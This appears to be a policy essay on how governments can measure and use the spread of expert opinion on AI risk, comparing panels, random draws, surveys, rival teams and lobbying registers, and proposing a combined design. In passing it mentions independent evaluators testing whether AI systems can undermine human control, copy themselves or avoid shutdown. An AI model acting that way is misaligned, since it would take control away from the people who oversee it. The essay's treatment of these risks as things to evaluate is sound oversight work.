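Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and every adviser should have to disclose their ties, but it can backfire. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, the average value they suggested rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt that the warning excused them. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure. Scientists with reputations to protect may behave better than the advisers in this experiment. Still, disclosure does very little good if officials treat the advice the same way after reading it.

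Recusal, in which conflicted members stand aside, addresses the conflict directly but leaves fewer experts to draw on. Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA advisers in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012, after complaints that committees were struggling to fill seats. Excluding conflicted experts can also distort estimates of expert opinion. In the invented country of 1,000 experts, barring company staff would leave only the academics, and even a perfect sample of them would understate support for view A by ten percentage points. Governments can reasonably deny conflicted experts a vote on a panel's conclusions, but surveys of the field should still include them and break down the results by respondents' ties to developers.

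The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, has long admitted experts with conflicts of interest as "invited specialists". They may contribute what they know but may not draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. An AI panel could similarly question a developer's staff for a day about how they test for dangerous capabilities, and then deliberate without them. This takes little effort and preserves most of the information. But panel members must know what to ask, and a witness who answers every question honestly can still leave out the worst result, so the panel also needs someone who has seen the developer's files.

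Independent reviewers with confidential access can fill that role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access to the company's information. One of Anthropic's stated criteria is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese press that the team has six members, works on company hardware in company offices, and can publish its risk analysis without a company veto.

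Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

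METR's record is evidence that these ties have not made it docile. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and METR then reviewed the changes it expected the company to make. But any reviewer who knows that the company can end the arrangement has a reason to withhold some criticisms, and readers can't see the ones it withholds.

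Cotra (2026) raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI reviewers have no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that reviewers could verify. Reviewers therefore have to rely on judgement, and other researchers can't correct or build on that judgement if the evidence stays secret. METR reduced this problem in its assessment of research speed at Anthropic by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still had to take the main finding largely on trust.

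Every extra holder of confidential data gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. It also disclosed that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

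Governments could fix some of these weaknesses by appointing and paying the reviewers themselves, giving them a legal right of access, and requiring them to submit a full confidential report to the regulator or a parliamentary committee as well as a public one. The reviewers would answer to someone other than the company. They would need security clearance and strict limits on later work for developers, which would deter some good candidates. Rotating them every few years would help stop them growing too close to the staff they review, but it would also remove people who had just learned how the company works.

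Employing its own testers is the most expensive option for a government, and it still doesn't eliminate ties to developers. The UK institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what a frontier developer pays. It hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Those backgrounds are much of the reason the institute can test frontier models. The more serious risk may be that testers who hope to work for a developer will be tempted to write lenient reports on its models. A paid waiting period before such a move would reduce that temptation, but it would also add to the wage bill and make the posts harder to fill.

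## Which designs would best represent the spread of expert opinion?

Conflict-of-interest rules govern what experts with ties to developers may do once a government has found them, but don't help governments reach experts they never hear from. Five designs might help governments reach those experts: an appointed panel with an open call and quotas, a random draw from a published list, a standing survey, rival teams that must state what would change their minds, and lobbying with better disclosure and funding for groups that officials seldom hear from.

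Any of these designs could miss part of the expert population, or let a company, campaign group or minister bias the result. The participants might never see confidential evidence. The exercise might also cost too much, finish too late, or fail to convince the officials who asked for it.

### Appointed panels

Officials already know how to use an appointed panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes one, designed before governments agreed on the UN's current 40-member panel. It would have an expert committee of 15 to 20 people, chosen from open nominations and excluding anyone with current ties to industry or a government. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council, and each of four working groups could include up to three specialists with industry ties. The main report would cover all credible positions on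 an issue.

This arrangement lets companies contribute what they know without drafting the conclusions. But the committee decides which positions are credible, and it may have no member who holds a minority view. If 5% of a field holds a view and the 20 members resemble a random sample of the field, there is a 36% chance that none of them holds it. Quotas for region or gender barely change that figure unless the view is more common in some of those groups.

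Technology assessment offices that serve legislatures face less pressure to reach consensus. At the US Office of Technology Assessment, each study had an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, but the office's own staff wrote the report and the panel didn't have to endorse it. The staff could therefore describe a dispute without negotiating every sentence. A board of 12 legislators, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work.

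The US Office of Technology Assessment often took more than a year to complete a study, and by the end it cost about $20 million a year. It closed after the House majority changed, even though its board was split evenly between the parties. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, still operates and is best known for four-page briefings, which are quicker to produce but leave little room to explain how many experts hold each view.

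### Drawing experts by lot

A lottery prevents officials from choosing the members, provided nobody can rig the draw. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has long used one to fill the committee that picks its leaders. It publishes a list of volunteers and draws ten voting members using a published formula and public random numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can check the outcome. At most two can come from the same employer, which limits what a large company can gain by urging its staff to volunteer.

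How well a random draw reflects a field depends mainly on its size. If a share p of the field holds a view, then in 95% of draws the share among n people will fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split. The chance that the draw includes nobody from a minority with share m is (1 − m)ⁿ.

| People drawn | Margin when opinion is evenly split | Chance of missing a 5% minority | Chance of missing a 1% minority |
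|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 15 points | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.6% | 37% |
| 400 | 5 points | Negligible | 2% |

These figures apply when the field is much larger than the draw. If the list had only 1,000 names, a draw of 400 would come within about 4 points.

A random panel of 40 is a poor way to measure opinion, because it could easily show 35% or 65% support for a view when the field is evenly split. It is better for gathering arguments, since it has an 87% chance of including at least one member of a 5% minority. But there is a 40% chance that it includes none or only one, and a single member would have to defend the position alone.

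The arithmetic also holds only if everyone picked agrees to serve. If most people refuse, the panel consists of those with the time and the interest, and the draw loses much of its purpose. Governments could pay members properly and replace anyone who refuses with someone from a similar job and field, but the panel would still include only people willing to serve.

A lottery can't make the chosen experts impartial. In the 2000s, Spain randomly chose eligible academics for the committees that decided who could become a professor, which prevented candidates from choosing their judges. But Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) found that candidates did considerably better when the draw gave them a co-author or former supervisor as a judge.

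### Asking the whole field

A survey can reach far more people than a panel. Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, proposed a permanent body to survey scientists across all fields, the Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus. Times Higher Education's *‘Institute for scientific facts’ aims to smash fake news* (2023) reported plans to poll up to 100,000 scientists.

For the first trial question, in 2022, Vickers asked Durham scientists whether they agreed that colours exist only in the mind, according to the news site Coda Story. He expected a consensus, but they argued about what the question meant, which made the data nearly worthless.

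In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues ran the main pilot described in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. They asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Most of the scientists got a very short email from a colleague at their own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. Within four weeks, 33.9% had replied, more than double the response rate in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, and 93.2% of those who replied agreed with the statement.

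The pilot also showed how easily such a figure can change as more people reply. Agreement was 95.2% halfway through and fell after a reminder. By calculation, only about 89% of the 2,302 people who replied in the second half agreed. People who answer at once evidently differ a little from those who need a reminder, and the two-thirds who never answered may differ more.

Wording mattered much more. At Argentina's national research council only 78% agreed, so the team went back six months later with a Spanish statement that avoided the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". This time 142 of 143 agreed. The team suspects that scientists there found the original phrase awkward, or took it as a test of their philosophy because the email came from a philosopher. If wording can change answers that much on the cause of COVID-19, officials shouldn't rely on a single question about AI catastrophe.

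A survey of AI experts that copied two of the pilot's practical choices would exclude the staff of every frontier developer. Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, who seldom have public email addresses. They also dropped any field with fewer than ten people at an institution, to protect anonymity. A government could instead require developers to forward the invitation to eligible staff, and could then publish one combined result for all developers.

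The pilot's network now operates as C-SCOPE, and more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in its 2024–27 phase. It does not have the building full of researchers that Vickers once hoped for.

Economists have run smaller standing panels for longer. The best known is at the University of Chicago's business school, which has put short policy statements to about 40 prominent economists since the early 2010s. Members rate how strongly they agree and how confident they are, and the school publishes every answer under the member's name. Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the early answers and found broad agreement, especially on questions with a large research literature, and no sign of liberal and conservative camps.

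Named answers let readers see who believes what and probably discourage careless replies, but few employees of an AI developer could answer candidly under their own names. The organisers also choose the panel's members, largely from a few leading American universities, so the panel may agree more than economists as a whole do.

Whoever pays for a survey may influence its questions. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis or results. Vickers and colleagues think an international organisation should run any large version of their network, so that no single country dominates the choice of questions.

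James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at Bristol, objects to polling scientists at all. He told Coda Story that science is not "a flat structure where people vote", and that scientific institutions usually ask a subcommittee to write a detailed report. He is right that a count of opinions leaves out the reasons for them, but a minister also needs to know how many experts hold each view, which a subcommittee's report seldom includes.

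### Rival teams

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a question, using methods both sides accept as fair. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert put in 31.

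The sceptics and the worried group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their views. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

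The project was more successful at identifying what the two sides disagreed about. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A minister who heard only the figures 0.12% and 20% would not learn that much of the dispute was about timing.

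Each side also had to look for cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and would shift its estimate the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would on average close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The two sides' best cruxes also mostly differed. The worried experts cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, so research that resolved one side's doubts could fail to change the other side's estimate.

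The project's participants were not a representative sample of expert opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, which left out the middle of the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, suggested the worried experts, as did members of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. Having 11 people on each side could also make expert opinion look evenly split, although nobody had counted how many experts each side represented.

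Adversarial collaborations in other subjects have had somewhat better results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. Most found the work harder than a normal collaboration but thought the result was better. They rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the findings leave out collaborations that failed.

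The science court was a more formal version of the same idea. In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that scientists on opposite sides of a public controversy should argue before judges from other scientific fields, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to government. A presidential task force took up the plan in 1976, and critics attacked it as naive or authoritarian (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). Political support faded after that year's election. Minnesota considered using the procedure in a power line dispute, but no government ever gave it a full trial.

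Allan Mazur, a sociologist who helped to draft the plan, ran his own small trial, using a dispute over the possible health effects of high-voltage lines in New York State. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years without discussing their disagreements directly. As Mazur (1993) describes in *The Science Court*, he asked the scientists who warned of a hazard for a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable. After a revision, the opponents accepted most of the list as a fair statement of what was in dispute.

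From this and a few university hearings that Kantrowitz ran, Mazur concluded that the judges were unnecessary. The two sides disagreed on fewer facts than anyone had thought, and the data to settle those disagreements didn't exist. The useful products were a list of agreed facts and a shorter list of disputed ones, and a referee could help the two sides write both.

Mazur's adversaries found common ground more easily than the AI forecasters did, probably because they were arguing about measurable physical effects. An AI exercise should therefore begin with claims that people can check now, such as what a model did in a particular test, and treat the probability of catastrophe separately.

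Getting both sides to take part is harder. Mazur found that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to participate, while the winning side had to be pushed. If a government let AI developers and their critics refuse, whichever side was winning would have good reason to do so.

### Registers and funded access

Lobbying will continue under any of these designs, so a government might as well make it more transparent. Ireland requires organisations that lobby to file returns three times a year, listing whom they contacted, what they discussed and what result they wanted. Canada requires monthly reports of arranged conversations with senior officials. US federal filings name the chamber or agency that a lobbyist contacted but not the individual official, so nobody can use them to count a senator's meetings.

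A register makes unequal access visible, but it omits the experts who never get a meeting. The remedy is to fund their participation. Since the 1980s, California has reimbursed consumer groups for taking part in utility regulation if the regulator decides they made a substantial contribution. The European Union has given grants to Finance Watch, a group that began in 2011 after members of the European Parliament complained that nobody was balancing the banks' lobbyists.

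Even partial funding could help. In the invented country of 1,000 experts, policymakers heard from 20% of the company experts and 2.5% of the academics, which made 40% support for view A look like 63%. If grants raised the academics' rate to 10%, policymakers would hear from 80 academics, 24 of whom hold view A, and the same 40 company experts, 32 of whom hold it. Support would then appear to be 56 out of 120, or 47%, reducing the error from 23 percentage points to 7.

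That result depends on the grants going to typical academics. A regulator that reimburses only "substantial" contributions may favour groups it already finds useful, and groups that have to wait for reimbursement need savings to take part. A grant can also make its recipients cautious about criticising the government.

### How the designs compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the precedents above. No government has tried all five designs on the same question.

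| | Appointed panel | Random draw | Standing survey | Rival teams | Open lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Often misses small minorities | Good with hundreds, patchy with 40 | Best, if enough people reply | Poor; leaves out the middle | Depends on who gets funding |
| Resistance to manipulation | Weak against whoever appoints | Strong once the list is fixed | Vulnerable to slanted wording | Each side checks the other | Weak |
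| Confidential evidence | Possible with clearance | Possible, but vetting takes time | Almost none | Possible if both sides see it | Mostly companies' own |
| Speed | Months to years | Months | Days to weeks | About two months | Immediate |
| Cost to government | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low to medium |
| Acceptance by officials | High | Little tested | Uncertain | Low if one side refuses | High |

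Of the five designs, only a survey can measure the spread of expert opinion well, but it gives a minister almost no reasons for those opinions and no access to secret evidence. Panels and rival teams can supply both, and they don't need to be representative if a survey has already measured the spread.

### A combined design

Suppose a parliament gives the whole job to a technology office like the one Congress had, with a board split between the parties. The office publishes a rule for who belongs on its list of experts. People might qualify if they have published at least two papers on the capabilities, safety or effects of frontier AI in the past three years, or have spent two years testing, securing or regulating frontier models. Biologists, economists and others could qualify with one relevant paper. People can nominate themselves, and developers must pass the invitation to every eligible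 employee. The office publishes the names, except those of company staff who ask for anonymity, and closes the list before anyone chooses a question.

The office then surveys a random sample of the experts on the list. If the list has 5,000 names, it draws 600, pays them for their time and follows up until two-thirds have answered, which gives 400 replies. Emailing 2,667 people once and getting a 15% response would also give 400 replies, with almost the same calculated margin of error, but it would leave much more uncertainty about the views of everyone invited. If 40% of the replies favour view A, the share among everyone invited must lie between 27% and 60% when two-thirds answer, but could be anywhere from 6% to 91% when only 15% do.

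The office should test its questions on a small group first and give random halves of the sample different wordings. It should also repeat a few questions every six months, as the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do with its standing panel, so that officials can see how opinion changes. It would present the results as a plot of individual answers, with separate figures for company staff, academics and others.

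A panel of 24 then works out the reasons behind the experts' views. Suppose the survey finds that 40% of experts hold view A, 55% view B and 5% view C. A panel drawn purely at random would have a 29% chance of including nobody who holds view C. The office instead draws four members by lot from those who hold view C and ten from each of the other two groups, choosing only among people who agreed to serve. It can also balance employers and regions within each group. A statistician outside the panel keeps the record linking names to survey answers.

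The panel doesn't vote on which view is right, because its seats are deliberately out of proportion. With a referee's help, it writes Mazur's two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts. For each disputed fact, the members of each group state what evidence would change their estimate, by how much, and when it might be available. They rate the claims privately before drafting and may publish minority statements. A few members with security clearance question developers' staff and read the confidential test results.

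The last step is a published reply from government. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 offers a model. Under the Act, an independent committee reports on progress each year and ministers must respond to its points. For AI, ministers could have 60 days to say which findings they accept, what they will do about them, and what evidence they have against any they reject. They would still be free to accept or reject any finding.

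A full round takes 16 weeks: two for testing questions, four for the survey, eight for the panel and two for publication. A year with one full round costs about $1.25 million, excluding secure facilities, which is modest by government standards. That total consists of $60,000 for 400 survey respondents at $150 each, $288,000 for 24 panel members at $800 a day for 15 days, and $900,000 for six staff at $150,000 each.

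### False balance

Four of the panel's 24 seats, or 17%, go to a view that only 5% of the experts hold. A newspaper could report the panel as a three-way split. Giving a fringe view such prominence is called false balance, and long lists of names can have the same effect. Mazur recalls that in the 1970s the *New York Times* carried one advertisement in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power and another in which hundreds supported it. Neither list showed what share of scientists agreed. Vickers and colleagues calculate that if there are ten million scientists in the world, a theory could have 1,000 signatures against it and still have 99.99% support.

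Printing the survey shares at the top of the panel's report and beside every minority statement helps less than one might hope. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) gave all the volunteers in a study a full count of how a panel of experts had divided on various issues. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling lopsided issues from evenly split ones.

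The office could reduce the effect by setting a threshold, such as 5%, below which a view gets a paragraph but no reserved seats. It could also publish the survey a few weeks before the panel's report, so that officials see the numbers before the arguments. Large groups of researchers hold very different views on the probability of AI catastrophe, so a false consensus is probably the greater danger on that question for now. False balance would matter more on a question where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether criminals use AI for fraud.

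### Packing the list

People who can't influence the draw may try to change the list it draws from. Suppose a company finds 100 more employees who meet the rule and hold view A, and adds them to the invented country's list of 1,000 experts. The share of the list holding view A rises from 40% (400 of 1,000) to about 45% (500 of 1,100).

Fixing each group's weight in advance reduces this effect. If company experts always count for a fifth of the total, the newcomers raise support for view A among them from 80% to 87%, but raise the overall figure only to 41%. However, someone has to choose that share, and developers and universities will both argue about it. The office should publish the result with and without the weights, and show separately how people who joined the list in the past year answered.

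A company could also tell its staff how to answer, but anonymity makes that order hard to enforce, and the published plot would show suspiciously uniform answers from one type of employer. The rule on who qualifies is easier to abuse, because a minister who disliked the results could narrow it to exclude experts with unwelcome views. Changing the rule should therefore require support from both parties on the board and take effect only after the next survey.

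### Unequal expertise

A random draw gives someone who has studied loss of control for ten years the same chance of selection as someone who published two papers on AI in hospitals. That will seem absurd to many scientists. Vickers and colleagues found that physicists were as likely as other scientists to agree about the cause of COVID-19, but that question was famous and settled, and most questions about frontier AI are neither.

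Knowing more about a subject doesn't always make people better at predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters and by specialists in risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. Accuracy on short-range questions may be weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophe by 2100, but the result is a reason not to let specialists alone define the range of reasonable opinion.

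The office can avoid choosing between broad and specialist opinion by asking every respondent how well they know each risk and publishing two figures, one for the whole list and one for the people who know the risk best. If 12% of the list and 45% of the specialists expect serious harm from some AI capability, the panel should spend its time finding out why the two groups differ.

### Reports that come too late

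Sixteen weeks is quick for a scientific panel but slow for an official who has to respond to a newly released model this week. The survey can go faster if the list already exists. When Vickers used the same method to survey 1,176 astrobiologists in 2024, 30% replied within 72 hours. Of those early respondents, 88.8% agreed with the statement, compared with 86.5% of all respondents after two weeks.

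In an emergency, the office could publish a provisional result after three days, with a warning that late replies tend to shift the result. It would have to keep its panel members on call and renew their security clearances in advance. A three-day poll would still be useless for questions that depend on secret test results, because most respondents wouldn't have seen them. The government's own testers are a better source for those questions.

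### Officials who ignore the result

Science courts and the Office of Technology Assessment both lost their political backing after an election, and no statistical method protects against that. Ministers who are getting the policy they want also have little reason to commission a survey that might embarrass them. A law that sets the date of each survey round would at least take away their choice of whether to hold one.

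Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which gives the summaries some protection. The German policy institute SWP (2025) says one of the panel's core functions is to create an authoritative but "politically legitimized consensus". The combined design gives up that protection so that governments can't edit out the disagreement.

It could recover some of it by involving officials earlier. Ministers, opposition parties, developers and their critics could all comment on the draft questions and say beforehand which results would matter to their decisions. If a minister said in March that a 10% risk would justify mandatory testing, and most experts put the risk higher in July, the minister would be expected to explain any decision not to require it. The minister could still refuse, but both the refusal and the survey results would be on record.
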